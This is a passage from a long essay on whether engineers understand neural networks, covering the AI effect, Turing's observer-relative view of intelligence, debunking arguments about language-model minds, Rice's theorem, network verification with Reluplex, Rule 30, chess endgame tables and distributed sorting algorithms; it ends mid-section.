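Some skills have a compact description. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player can avoid ever losing by following three rules. The board game Go seems to be different. People have long tried to reduce good play to rules in instructional books, with limited success. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that any short list of rules for Go leaves out many minor ones that together would greatly improve play. They also report that engineers had found it hard to compress networks trained on ImageNet below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that even the compressed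 versions made no sense to a human reader.

They attribute this to the world itself, which is full of arbitrary detail. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song mentions red ones. No principle implies these facts, so a system must store them in some form to use them. If most of what a network stores is like this, no one will find a short account of the whole network that still works.

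The argument is persuasive for balloons but less so for Go. Lillicrap and Kording point out that there are about 10^1600 plausible games of Go, but a short method can cover a very large number of cases. The method in Levesque's pamphlet, for example, can add any of 10^200 lists of numbers. Go also involves no objects like balloons, since a page or two of rules defines the whole game. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned Go from those rules alone by playing against itself. In principle, anyone with the training code, the rules and the same random numbers could reproduce its weights exactly, as long as the hardware repeated every calculation in the same way. Its weights therefore have a fairly short description in the sense of Kolmogorov complexity.

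AlphaZero's training recipe doesn't explain how it picks a move. Running the recipe takes a vast amount of computing and only produces the weights, which still have to be explained. Minimax similarly defines perfect play in Go in a few lines, but no computer could finish the search. People want a description that is both short and quick enough to use. Lillicrap and Kording had something like this in mind when they imagined an intermediate language in which programmers could write a strong Go network without training it.

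Gyges suspects that if a system were as efficient as possible, the only correct explanation of what it does would be the whole system. This may be true of an ideal system, but present networks are not that efficient, since engineers can often shrink them a good deal before they perform worse.

A partial description of a system can still explain some of what it does. The woman who bet on the chess game knew only that the engine looked three moves ahead. She could not have rebuilt the engine from that fact, but she could explain a whole class of its mistakes and exploit them. Similarly, many particular things a network does might have short, true descriptions even if the network as a whole has none.

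People who say that builders don't understand networks disagree about whether simple laws for them can be found. Some compare a network to a gas. Physicists knew how a single particle moves well before they could explain temperature and pressure by the motion of enormous numbers of particles, and they learned something new when they did. If the comparison holds, researchers should expect to find simple laws for networks too. Lillicrap and Kording, writing mainly about the brain, doubted that it holds there, because the atoms in a gas are all alike and quickly lose any trace of their past, while each cell in a brain may be different, with a memory that goes back to the animal's birth. The same doubt applies to a network's weights, since training sets each one separately. Lillicrap and Kording did not claim to have shown that a compact account is impossible, but they thought researchers might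 look for a proof that it is.

### The word "understand"

David Chalmers proposed a test in *Verbal Disputes* (2011) for whether people are just arguing about a word. They stop using the word and see whether they still disagree. Much of the dispute over whether builders understand their systems would disappear if everyone stopped using "understand".

All sides accept that builders know the arithmetic, the training procedure and the goal, but usually cannot state the rules by which a large trained network gets from input to output. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) makes the same distinction, calling the training procedure transparent and the trained network opaque, because no one can survey everything that governs the network's behaviour. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) describes a trained network as fully transparent mathematically but largely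 unintelligible in what its parts mean. Guest and colleagues could agree with nearly all of this and still dislike the word "opaque".

Lillicrap and Kording say that scientists best understand networks through their learning rules, layouts and objectives, which is close to Guest and colleagues' list of what engineers know. Their conclusions differ but can both be true. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that the trained network remains poorly understood, while Guest and colleagues conclude that there is nothing mysterious about it.

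Part of the dispute is about what scientists should say in public. Guest and colleagues worry that calling networks black boxes encourages people to think that a network might have a mind. Some of their critics share this worry and agree that "nobody knows how it works" is a bad reason to believe that something is conscious. These critics would rather argue against that inference while admitting that nobody fully knows how the networks work. That seems better, because readers who find out that engineers don't know the algorithm a network uses may distrust everything else the sceptics have told them.

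Guest and colleagues hold that a network contains data and correlations, while their critics think it may also contain procedures that work on cases unlike any in the data. Researchers can investigate this factual disagreement for a given network by looking for such a procedure and interfering with it. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) recommends trusting an account of a network's workings once further experiments have confirmed it. It adds that the best evidence for a method is that it uncovers a mechanism nobody had thought of, since researchers who look only for simple mechanisms they expect may find little else.

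Another open question is how much of a large network anyone will be able to describe in this way. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (August 2026) still calls interpreting networks with billions of parameters an unsolved problem. Progress on it would also test the claim that builders already understand everything there is to understand about their networks. If researchers found the part of a chess network's weights that limits it to looking three moves ahead, and changed that part so the network looked four moves ahead, the builders would learn something about the network that they did not know when they finished building it.

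## Whether explaining the mechanism explains the intelligence away

If the builders of a chess network found the part that limits how far it looks ahead, they would understand the network better, but some people might then consider it less intelligent. Weizenbaum expected readers to react this way to ELIZA, and Turing had noticed the same reaction to machines in general. Whether the reaction is justified depends on what the explanation has shown, not on how common the reaction is among observers.

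### The AI effect

Researchers in artificial intelligence have long complained that people stop calling an ability intelligence once a machine has it. *The AI effect today* (Krašovec, 2025) quotes the historian Pamela McCorduck, who wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, there was "a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking".

The quotation researcher Garson O'Toole (2024), in *Quote*, dates McCorduck's remark to 1979 and lists many shorter versions of the complaint. Also in 1979, Douglas Hofstadter credited Larry Tesler with the line "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Anonymous versions from 1982 include "If it's useful, it isn't AI" (May) and "If you can understand how it works, it isn't AI" (September). Beau Sheil made much the same point in 1983. "If it works, it isn't AI" appeared anonymously in 1984 and was attributed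 to Edward Feigenbaum by 1988.

People usually attribute the best-known version, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore", to McCarthy. O'Toole found it in books by Nick Bostrom, Melanie Mitchell and Mustafa Suleyman, which all cite the same 2012 article. The earliest attribution he found dates from October 2011, just after McCarthy's death. McCarthy may well have said it, but there is little evidence that he did.

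These sayings give different reasons why an ability might stop being called intelligent. It might be because the ability works, because it is useful or because people understand it, and only the last reason concerns explanation. The roboticist Rodney Brooks clearly meant understanding when he remarked in 2002 that people dismiss each piece of intelligence as just computation once they have worked it out. Some of the other sayings may only describe how research fields get their names. O'Toole gives the example of programs for algebra and calculus, which began as artificial intelligence and now belong to the study of algorithms. People can relabel the programs this way without judging whether they are intelligent. Tesler's line has versions about the research field and about intelligence itself. Garry Kasparov quoted the second in 2017 as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet".

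The sayings are also poor evidence of how often anyone changed their mind. They come mostly from researchers who felt critics had treated them unfairly. The critics who dismissed a chess program in 1997 may not have been the people who earlier thought chess required intelligence.

Krašovec offers a psychological explanation. People experience their own intelligence as self-awareness, he argues, so they find it hard to imagine one without the other. When a machine performs well but is plainly not self-aware, they deny that it is intelligent. He contrasts this AI effect with the ELIZA effect, the tendency to see a mind in a simple program. He thinks the ELIZA effect was common when programs were weak, and the AI effect became common as they improved. This is plausible, but he supports it with examples of what critics have written, not with measurements. Krašovec himself calls early rule-based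 programs unintelligent because they only applied preset rules. So someone can complain about the AI effect and still think that only some mechanisms deserve to be called intelligent.

People can also have a good reason to change their minds about whether a task requires intelligence. Suppose a man believes that only an intelligent player could beat the world chess champion, and then a machine does it by searching millions of positions a second. He can conclude that the machine is intelligent, or that he was wrong about what chess requires. The second conclusion may be correct, and he could only have reached it by learning how the machine works. But it becomes suspicious if he concludes the same about every task a machine masters and can never say what kind of machine he would count as intelligent.

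McCarthy is supposed to have complained about the AI effect, but he was not much impressed by Deep Blue. In *AI as Sport*, a book review published a month after the match, McCarthy (1997) wrote that a machine needed many millions of times as much computing as a person to play at this level, and he took this as a measure of how little researchers understood intelligence. Chess was supposed to serve artificial intelligence as the fruit fly *Drosophila* had served genetics. He thought the field had instead developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding racing fruit flies.

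McCarthy listed three things human chess players do that tournament programs had given up or never had. People examine only the promising moves. They quickly reject a move that resembles one that failed in a similar position. They also divide the board into areas, think about each separately, and then consider how they affect each other. To show why this last ability matters, he imagined chess on a board 8 squares deep and 32 wide. If each quarter of that board offered about 40 moves, a program searching the whole board four ply deep would have to examine 160⁴, or about 655 million, sequences. Searching each quarter separately would take about 10 million in total. McCarthy expected people to play almost as well as on a normal board, but he expected existing kinds of programs to be unable to search deeply.

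McCarthy's objection was that Deep Blue lacked mechanisms that harder problems would require, not that he could follow how it worked. He would have been more impressed by a program that had those mechanisms, even if he understood it just as well.

### Turing's observer

Turing wrote in a 1948 report, under the heading "Intelligence as an emotional concept", that whether people regard something as intelligent depends as much on their own state of mind and training as on the thing itself (quoted in Proudfoot 2020, *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*). If they can explain and predict its behaviour, or see little plan in it, they have "little temptation to imagine intelligence". Two people might therefore disagree about whether the same object is intelligent because one of them has "found out the rules of its behaviour".

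Turing suggested a chess experiment in which an operator works out moves with pencil and paper by following written rules. A rather weak player in another room plays either the operator or another weak player, and may find it hard to tell which. Turing said he had tried a less tidy version of the experiment.

Turing returned to the subject on BBC radio in January 1952, in a discussion titled *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952). He remarked that once people can see cause and effect at work in a brain, they stop calling it thinking and regard it as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work". Because he was talking about brains, anyone who trusts this reaction to machines has to consider whether it would also rule out thinking in people.

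Proudfoot reads Turing as treating intelligence the way philosophers often treat colour. On this view, a thing is red if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions, and a computer is intelligent if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted imitation game. Proudfoot had argued earlier, in *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"* (2014), that this does not make intelligence a matter of taste, because not every observer is qualified to judge and because Turing said that the object's own properties matter too.

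On this reading, an engineer who discovers a machine's rules does not make it less intelligent. The interrogator never sees the rules, and Turing agreed when the mathematician Max Newman said in the broadcast that nobody may go behind the scenes to criticise the method. But the comparison with colour fails here, because a physicist who knows why a tomato reflects red light still sees it as red, whereas Turing thought that finding out the rules changes how people see a machine. If the average interrogator learned how such machines worked and was no longer impressed, an unchanged machine would apparently stop being intelligent. The Lovelace Test had the same problem. Proudfoot could reply that a normal observer, by definition, doesn't know the mechanism, but she would then need to explain why that observer is a better judge than the engineer.

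### Surveys and experiments

Turing's remark implies that people who learn how a system works will rate it as less intelligent. Several studies examine closely related questions but do not test this prediction.

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found, using data from several countries and six further studies, that people who knew less about AI were typically more receptive to using it. People in four surveys expected the opposite. Those who knew less were more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe when it did something that seemed to require uniquely human qualities. The researchers warn that efforts to demystify AI might make it less appealing.

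The study measured receptivity rather than judgements of intelligence, though its result sounds very like Weizenbaum's crumbling magic. Differences in how capable people thought AI was did not explain the result. Someone might therefore lose the sense of magic, and some interest in the product, without thinking it any less capable.

Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming's 2024 survey of 300 US residents seems to point the other way. Most participants attributed at least some subjective experience to large language models, and those more familiar with AI, measured by how often they used the models, attributed more. But a person can talk to a chatbot every day without learning how it works, and people who see a mind in a chatbot may also choose to use it more.

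*The Embodied Hijack* describes research in which people kept seeing a mind in a system after researchers had told them it was artificial. It also cites a review which found that users ascribe beliefs, intentions and goals even to systems they admit have none. But learning that something is a machine is different from learning how it works. Nearly everyone who admired Deep Blue knew it was a machine. And users who ascribe beliefs to a system they admit has none may only be speaking figuratively, like someone who says a car doesn't want to start.

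None of these results shows whether people think a system is less intelligent after learning how it works. In a direct test, two groups would see the same conversations or chess games. One group would then read an explanation of how the program works, while the other read an equally long text about something irrelevant, such as the history of the company that made it. Both groups would then rate the program's intelligence. Ideally, the test would include at least two programs, one as shallow as ELIZA and one that can draw conclusions from what a user types. Ratings should fall about equally for both programs if explanation itself lowers them, but more for the shallow program if people are responding to what the explanation reveals.

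### Intelligence from unintelligent parts

Even if such a test showed that explaining how a machine works always lowers people's opinion of it, they might be wrong to think less of it. Daniel Dennett and Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, both gave a reason to think so.

Saying that a part of a woman's brain recognizes spoken words doesn't explain how she recognizes them, because the same question arises about that part. Dennett argued in *Brainstorms* (1978) that a psychologist may explain a clever ability as the work of a team of inner agents, provided that each agent is less clever than the whole. Each agent must then be a team of still duller ones, and so on until the agents' jobs are so simple, such as answering yes or no, that a machine could do them.

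Minsky made a similar argument in *The Society of Mind* (1986), using the example of a child building a tower of blocks. He imagined an agent called Builder that relies on other agents, including Add, which puts a block on the tower. Add in turn relies on Find, Get and Put. Builder only turns other agents on and off, but when they all work together, the child builds a tower. Minsky thought that any explanation of a mind must end with parts like these, which nobody would call smart.

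If they are right, an explanation of intelligence is unfinished if it still relies on intelligent parts. Finding that a machine consists of simple steps therefore cannot count against its intelligence, because a successful explanation of a person would reveal simple steps too.

McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, applied this argument to the match against Kasparov. Many commentators said that Deep Blue had no intelligence because it searched "blindly" through millions of moves. McDermott replied that the computations of a truly intelligent computer would look just as blind. He asked readers to suppose that a grandmaster's skill comes mostly from comparing the position with 10,000 others that he has studied. The right one occurs to him, and people call this insight because neither he nor they can see the comparison. If a computer did the same, everyone could watch it check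 the 10,000 positions one by one, and it would look like drudgery. McDermott still thought that Deep Blue had only a little intelligence, because it could do nothing but play chess.

The argument shows that having unintelligent parts doesn't make a whole unintelligent, but it gives no reason to think that any particular whole is intelligent. A toaster, for example, has unintelligent parts and isn't intelligent. The argument also doesn't affect every critic. Searle agreed that single nerve cells understand nothing and that brains made of them do, but he denied that a program could produce understanding by handling symbols. Samuel, who thought that machines lack a will, might have denied that a will could be explained by simpler parts. Dennett and Minsky's argument applies to anyone who accepts that human intelligence can be explained by its parts but still treats a machine's simple parts as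 evidence against its intelligence.

### Four kinds of debunking argument

A better argument against a machine's intelligence would rest on something in the explanation besides the simplicity of the parts. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine such arguments about large language models. They assume that when something converses coherently and seems to have opinions and interests, people have some reason to credit it with a mind until they learn otherwise. A debunking argument is meant to remove that reason by explaining the behaviour another way.

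Grzankowski and colleagues sort these arguments by the facts they rely on, which may concern the model's training or its mechanism. They also distinguish arguments that a mental ability is superfluous, because something else already explains the behaviour, from arguments that it is excluded, because the model lacks something that the ability requires. Their examples are roughly these:

| | The ability is superfluous | The ability is excluded |
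|---|---|---|
| **Training** | A model reports conscious experiences because it learned from texts in which people describe theirs. | A model cannot understand language, because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. |
| **Mechanism** | A model seems to assert things because it predicts the next word well, so it needs no beliefs. | A model cannot feel pain, because it only multiplies matrices and pain requires a body. |

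An argument that an ability is superfluous has to meet two conditions. The first, Competition, is that the debunking explanation conflicts with the one that appeals to the ability, so that accepting one means rejecting the other. "The wind opened the door" competes with "A neighbour opened the door", but "The push was strong enough to overcome the friction in the hinges" is compatible with both. The second condition, Better Explanation, is that the debunking explanation is the better of the two.

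### "It is only matrix multiplication"

A matrix is a table of numbers, and matrix multiplication is a compact way to write many weighted sums. If two units receive the inputs 2 and 1, and their weights are (1, 3) and (0, −1), one matrix multiplication gives both sums, 5 and −1. Most of the arithmetic in a language model has this form.

Strictly speaking, the claim that a network only multiplies matrices is false. Networks also apply fixed functions between the multiplications, such as one that replaces every negative number with 0. Without these functions, all the multiplications would be equivalent to a single one, and the network could not even detect whether exactly one of two switches is on. But the claim becomes true if a critic adds these functions to it.

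The improved claim still has trouble with Competition. Most people accept that a man can reach for a glass because he is thirsty and also because certain nerve cells fired. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that if these explanations are compatible, it is not obvious why explaining a language model's output by arithmetic should conflict with explaining it by reasoning. A critic must either debunk human thought in the same way or point to a relevant difference between humans and language models.

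Some philosophers think the explanations compete even in people. They argue that if the nerve cells are enough to move the arm, the thirst contributes nothing to the movement. Grzankowski and colleagues acknowledge this argument but note that many philosophers would sooner accept that an action can have two sufficient causes than deny that people ever act because of what they want. Either way, the argument doesn't help a critic who wants to attribute thoughts to people but not to machines.

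The claim also does badly on Better Explanation. Critics usually prefer it because it is simpler, explaining the output without beliefs or reasoning, but simplicity only decides between explanations that are otherwise equally good. Grzankowski and colleagues compare the two explanations on the Sally-Anne task, which tests whether someone can keep track of another person's false belief. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the test-taker is asked where Sally will look for it. If a model answers "in the basket" because it can represent what other people believe, it should also answer correctly in other stories about people with false beliefs. "It multiplies matrices" fits right and wrong answers equally well, so it doesn't predict which one the model will give.

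This comparison slightly understates what the arithmetic can predict. The slogan predicts nothing, but the weights and inputs determine every output, including answers that no psychological description would lead anyone to expect. Someone with enough time could use them to predict each answer, but the calculations wouldn't show what the answers have in common, as Putnam argued about the atoms of his peg. The psychological description could also be false even though it predicts better than the slogan. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* sets out the argument that people can predict a chatbot by treating it as a helpful, honest assistant with suitable beliefs and goals, and that the best explanation of this success is that the chatbot has something like those beliefs and goals. But a theatregoer can also predict an actor's behaviour on stage from the character's beliefs, even though the actor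 doesn't share them.

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that a system lacks an ability just because its workings can be described in simpler terms. By the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony, because it is only a set of hammers striking strings. They allow such an argument if it comes with evidence that a system fitting the simpler description cannot have the ability.

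Some mechanisms have been proved unable to do certain tasks. For example, no choice of weights lets a single unit in a neural network detect whether exactly one of two switches is on. Nobody has a comparable proof that matrix multiplications with simple functions between them cannot amount to reasoning.

Arguments that a system can't have an ability often claim that the ability requires something the system lacks. One such claim is that understanding language requires a history of communicating with other speakers. Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and did not mean to draw him, so Putnam denied that the trail by itself depicts him. Critics of language models similarly argue that a system can produce coherent text without meaning anything by it.

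Grzankowski and colleagues raise two objections to arguments of this kind. First, the model may meet the requirement, since a system trained on human text, and then on people's ratings of its answers, might learn to represent what people think and want. Second, the requirement may be mistaken. For example, language models have no bodies, but scientists disagree about whether feeling pain requires one. These objections show that the arguments are unproven, but not that their conclusions are false. They also show that the arguments depend mostly on a theory of understanding or pain, and very little on the fact that the model multiplies matrices.

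### Why ELIZA comes out differently

Grzankowski and colleagues mention ELIZA only in passing, as a program that might fool someone at first. Their two conditions explain why its script so badly undermines the claim that it is intelligent.

When ELIZA replied "What makes you think I am very helpful", it had only put the user's last two words into a stock phrase, as its script instructed. This explanation competes with the one a user might give, that ELIZA had understood a compliment. To understand it, ELIZA would have needed something that distinguished praise from an insult or from nonsense, and the script handled all three in the same way. The script is also the better explanation, because it lets us predict that a user who calls ELIZA very triangular will be asked "What makes you think I am very triangular", which nobody would expect of a listener who understood.

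The criticism that ELIZA was only moving electrical charges around in a computer's memory would have been as true as the claim about matrices, and as weak, because it applies equally to every program on the same machine. ELIZA's script, however, describes the program's procedure, which is Marr's middle level, so it can conflict with the belief that the program follows a different, more intelligent procedure.

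But describing the procedure doesn't always explain the intelligence away. Suppose a spectator says Deep Blue avoided a move because it saw a knight fork coming. The engineers reply that the search reached a position where a knight attacked the king and queen, and that the evaluation function gave this position a low score. Their explanation supports the spectator's, because it shows what "seeing the fork" amounted to. McDermott pointed out that chess masters could understand a log of Deep Blue's computations. IBM refused to give Kasparov the logs during the match, and McDermott compared handing them over to bugging the hotel room where a player discusses strategy with his assistants. The logs could reveal Deep Blue's strategy in this way, whereas ELIZA's script would not have revealed any opinion of the user's boyfriend.

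For a language model, the closest equivalent to explaining ELIZA by its script would be to claim that the model solves a problem by matching it to something superficially similar in its training data. Critics often support such claims by slightly changing a familiar problem. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon about to treat his son says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models still gave this answer when the riddle was changed to say that the mother had died in the crash, or that the surgeon was a man.

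This is real evidence of matching, but Grzankowski and colleagues warn against concluding from it that the models cannot reason at all. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two" without noticing that the question should say Noah. They can still reason about Bible stories when they pay attention. Other failures have nothing to do with reasoning. Models have miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry" partly because they receive the word in chunks, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as separate letters.

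### Reports of experience

Grzankowski and colleagues accept that some debunking explanations do compete. Their example is a language model that says it has conscious experiences. The model learned to predict text that includes countless descriptions of people's pains, pleasures and moods, and this plausibly fully explains why it can produce such descriptions. They think this explanation competes with the one that the model is reporting its own experiences.

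Training a language model to predict the next word does not rule out that it reasons in order to do so. To complete "2 + 2 =", a model has to produce the answer to a sum. To complete "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", it has to produce a conclusion that follows from the premises. It could memorize some examples, but one way to get better at many different problems is to learn a method for solving them. Predicting how people describe headaches is different, because a model does not seem to need a headache to do it, only the patterns in their descriptions.

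Debunking the report removes a piece of evidence but doesn't show that the report is false. If a man recites a memorized list of symptoms to his doctor, the recital is no evidence that he is ill, but he might still be ill. The fact that the words came from other people isn't enough to discredit a report, since children also learn to talk about pain by listening to others. A child's reports are credible partly because they accompany injuries and tears, and because the child has a body much like the listener's. A language model's reports would need support from some source other than the text it learned from.

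Grzankowski and colleagues, who call their position modest inflationism, are therefore more willing to credit models with beliefs and desires than with consciousness. On some theories, a belief is just an internal state that represents something and plays the right part in producing behaviour, whereas many theorists think consciousness requires much more. Grzankowski and colleagues admit that these simple theories may be incomplete as accounts of human belief, but argue that a system which satisfies one would still have a real, if thinner, kind of mental state. McCarthy had defended a similarly thin notion of belief for his thermostat. A critic who finds this notion too thin can accept all of Grzankowski and colleagues' arguments about debunking and still refuse to call such a state a belief.

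## How far a complete specification allows prediction

Someone who has a language model's weights and input may still not know what the model will do. Petricek (2020), in *Is deep learning a new kind of programming*, notes that being able to follow a program's steps would be enough for a Laplacean demon, an imaginary being that can calculate without limit. People can do only a limited amount of calculation, and for some questions about programs in general, no method of calculation always works.

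### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no tool can correctly determine for every program, given only its text, whether it doubles every number a user types in. His theorem covers every non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning any such property that some programs have and others lack. It does not cover properties of the text itself, such as whether it contains the word "if", because a tool can check those by reading.

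The proof starts from Turing's earlier result that no general method can always tell whether a program will finish or run for ever. Suppose there were a tool, H, that could. Someone could use it to write a program, D, that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would finish if given its own text as input. D then does the opposite, running for ever if H outputs yes and stopping if H outputs no. If D is given its own text, H's output about D is wrong whether it is yes or no.

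The doubling tool would make H possible. To find out whether a program M finishes on some input, a programmer could write a new program that takes a number, runs M on the original input, discards the result and then doubles the number. The new program doubles every number if M finishes, and never prints anything if M runs for ever. The doubling tool could distinguish these cases and so determine whether M finishes, which no tool can always do. For another property, the programmer replaces the doubling step with a program that has that property. If a program that never prints anything already has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.

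The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but many particular programs are easy to predict. A short proof shows that a two-line doubling program doubles its input. Automatic tools can also check a great deal of software if their users accept some false alarms or an occasional inconclusive result. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A computer with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so a program that receives no new input must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. In principle, one could wait until the program stops or repeats a state, but even 100 bits allow about 10³⁰ states, so the wait could be impractically long.

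### The cost of checking a network

A network of fixed size does a fixed number of calculations for each input and then stops, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it directly. The theorem could apply to an idealized language model that kept extending its own text and had unlimited memory for it. For a single pass through a network, every question about its outputs can be answered in principle, and the difficulty is the amount of computation required.

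*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studies networks built from ReLUs, units that replace any negative sum with 0. Suppose a network has two such units, which compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x) from the input x, and outputs the first minus the second. If x is positive, the output is x − 0, which is x. If x is negative, the output is 0 − (−x), which is also x. If x is 0, both units give 0, so the output is 0. These three cases prove that the output equals the input for infinitely many inputs, without running the network.

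The same method works for larger networks. Once the on or off state of every unit is fixed, the network is a linear formula, and standard methods can quickly check whether any input violates a linear requirement. But n units have 2ⁿ possible combinations of states. The networks that Katz and colleagues tested had 300 units each, which gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

They report that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. This means that one run of the network can confirm that a proposed input breaks the requirement, but nobody knows a method that always finds such an input, or rules it out, in a reasonable time. A fast general method would also solve thousands of other problems that computer scientists have long found hard. This is because ReLUs can act as logic gates. For example, if x and y are each 0 or 1, max(0, x + y − 1) is 1 only when both are 1. A network can therefore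 encode a logic puzzle so that the network's output can be 1 only if the puzzle has a solution.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many real networks are easier to verify. The Reluplex method keeps two values for each unit, the sum that goes in and the number that comes out. It allows these to be inconsistent at first, repairs the inconsistencies one by one, and considers a unit's on and off cases separately only when necessary. Katz and colleagues found that they could ignore many of the units. They applied the method to 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. They proved, for example, that the networks always report "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never do so if it is close and on a collision course. Earlier specialized tools had handled only very small networks, such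 as one with a single layer of 10 to 20 units between input and output. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) applies the approach to convolutional networks, which are often used for images.

Petricek called it tricky to prove anything about what a deep network does. The aircraft proofs show that it is possible when people can write the requirement as inequalities, such as a distance above a certain limit. Nobody knows how to write "gives honest advice" in that form, and large language models are far bigger than the aircraft networks. The proofs also explain very little, so an engineer who has one knows that the network will never clear a dangerous course but may still not know how it recognizes danger.

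### A rule worked by hand

Predicting one output of a known system requires no search through all its inputs, but the calculation may still be long. The physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome with much less work than going through the steps. One of the main examples in his book *A New Kind of Science* (2002) is Rule 30, which acts on a row of cells that each contain 0 or 1. Every cell changes at the same time, according to its own value and those of its two neighbours:

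- If the left neighbour is 0, the cell becomes 1 when it or its right neighbour is 1, and otherwise becomes 0.
- If the left neighbour is 1, the cell becomes 1 when it and its right neighbour are both 0, and otherwise becomes 0.

Starting from a single 1 with endless 0s on either side, the rule gives:

```
start         1
step 1       111
step 2      11001
step 3     1101111
step 4    110010001
```

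The middle cell is 0 at step 2, for instance, because it and its left neighbour were both 1 at step 1. The middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Wolfram found no pattern in it and suspected that there is no shortcut to its millionth value. In 2019, he offered a prize for settling whether the work needed to find the nth value must grow at least in proportion to n.

The left edge of the same pattern is easy to predict. From step 2 onwards, every row begins 1, 1, 0, and the fourth value is 0 at even steps and 1 at odd steps. The rule calculates each new fourth value from the second, third and fourth values of the row before. Because the second is 1 and the third is 0, the new fourth value is always the opposite of the old one. So we can predict that the row at step 1,000,000 begins 1, 1, 0, 0. Even if Wolfram is right about the middle column, some features of Rule 30 can be predicted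 without computing every step.

### Turing's number program

The Manchester program that Turing defied anyone to predict was also hard to predict, but because nobody else had its rules. He used it in his 1950 paper to answer the argument that humans cannot be machines because no set of rules covers everything a person should do. Turing agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct for every eventuality, such as a traffic light showing red and green together. But he thought that people's behaviour might still follow natural laws, and that nobody could ever claim to have searched enough to rule them out.

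If observation always revealed laws of behaviour, Turing argued, it should reveal how a small computer works within a reasonable time, "say a thousand years". He didn't believe anyone could do this with his program, which answered each sixteen-figure number within two seconds. In a thousand years, an observer who asked a question every two seconds would see about 16 billion replies, fewer than two for every million possible questions. Turing challenged people to work out the program but didn't prove that they couldn't, so a lucky observer might still have guessed the rule.

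Someone who had the code for Turing's program could work out its reply to any new number by following the code. Only working backwards from a reply to the number that produced it might still be hard. Modern methods of protecting passwords depend on this difference. Their code is public and easy to run forwards, but nobody knows a practical way to run it backwards. Turing's challenge to predict the replies without the code is good evidence that behaviour can look lawless from outside and still follow a short list of rules. It doesn't show that fully specified systems are unpredictable, because he kept the specification to himself.

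### Endgame tables

In chess endgames, the problem is nearly the opposite, because computers have produced perfect predictions that people often can't make sense of. These predictions are stored in tables, and a simple coin game shows how programmers build them. Two players take turns removing one or two coins from a pile, and whoever takes the last coin wins. A player who faces no coins has therefore lost. A player who faces one or two can take them all and win. A player who faces three must leave one or two, so three is a loss. Continuing in this way gives losses at 6, 9, 12 and so on, and wins everywhere else.

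For chess, a program starts from every checkmate possible with a certain set of pieces. It marks the positions from which a player can deliver one of these mates as wins, then marks those in which every legal move gives the opponent a win as losses. It keeps working backward in this way until it finds no new wins or losses, and the remaining positions are draws. By 2005, programmers had tables for every position with up to six pieces, including the kings, and later tables cover seven. A player who follows a table never makes a mistake, and looking up a position gives the result and the number of moves it will take with best play.

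Strong players have found this kind of play hard to follow. In the late 1970s, grandmaster Walter Browne tried to win with a queen against a rook while Ken Thompson's computer defended by looking up its moves in a table. Chess books listed this ending as a win, but Browne failed to finish within the 50 moves the rules allowed. He studied the ending, tried again and succeeded on the fiftieth move. Lewis Stiller later computed six-piece endings in which some wins take more than 200 moves. The Dutch writer and chess player Tim Krabbé called the moves beyond comprehension and thought a grandmaster would be no better at these endings than a beginner.

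A table explains a move in one sense, because it shows that the move wins in 30 while another takes 40 or gives up the win. It doesn't show what the winning positions have in common. In the coin game, the losing piles are the multiples of three, because the opponent can always answer one coin with two, or two with one, and leave a multiple of three again. A table for up to 1,000 coins gives the same predictions but leaves this out, and it is no use to someone with 1,001 coins. The grandmaster John Nunn studied endgame tables and drew from them principles that people can use, so at least some endings have short explanations. Stiller's longest wins may not have any.

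### Sorting without a controller

The biologist Michael Levin and his colleagues think that people overlook abilities even in programs they know completely. In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) looked for such abilities in sorting algorithms that computing students learn early. They wanted a model of how organs reach their places in an embryo, and chose sorting because its rules leave no room for an undiscovered mechanism. They used "intelligence" to mean some competence at reaching a goal despite obstacles.

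Normally, one program moves all the numbers in a list. Zhang and colleagues gave each of 100 numbers its own copy of the rules. In their version of bubble sort, a number swaps with its left neighbour if that neighbour is larger, or with its right neighbour if that neighbour is smaller. In their insertion sort, a number moves left past a larger one only when everything to its left is in order. In their selection sort, each number has a target position, which starts at the far left. The number swaps into that position unless a smaller number is already there, in which case its target moves one place to the right. In some runs, they "froze" up to three numbers, which then stopped following the rules.

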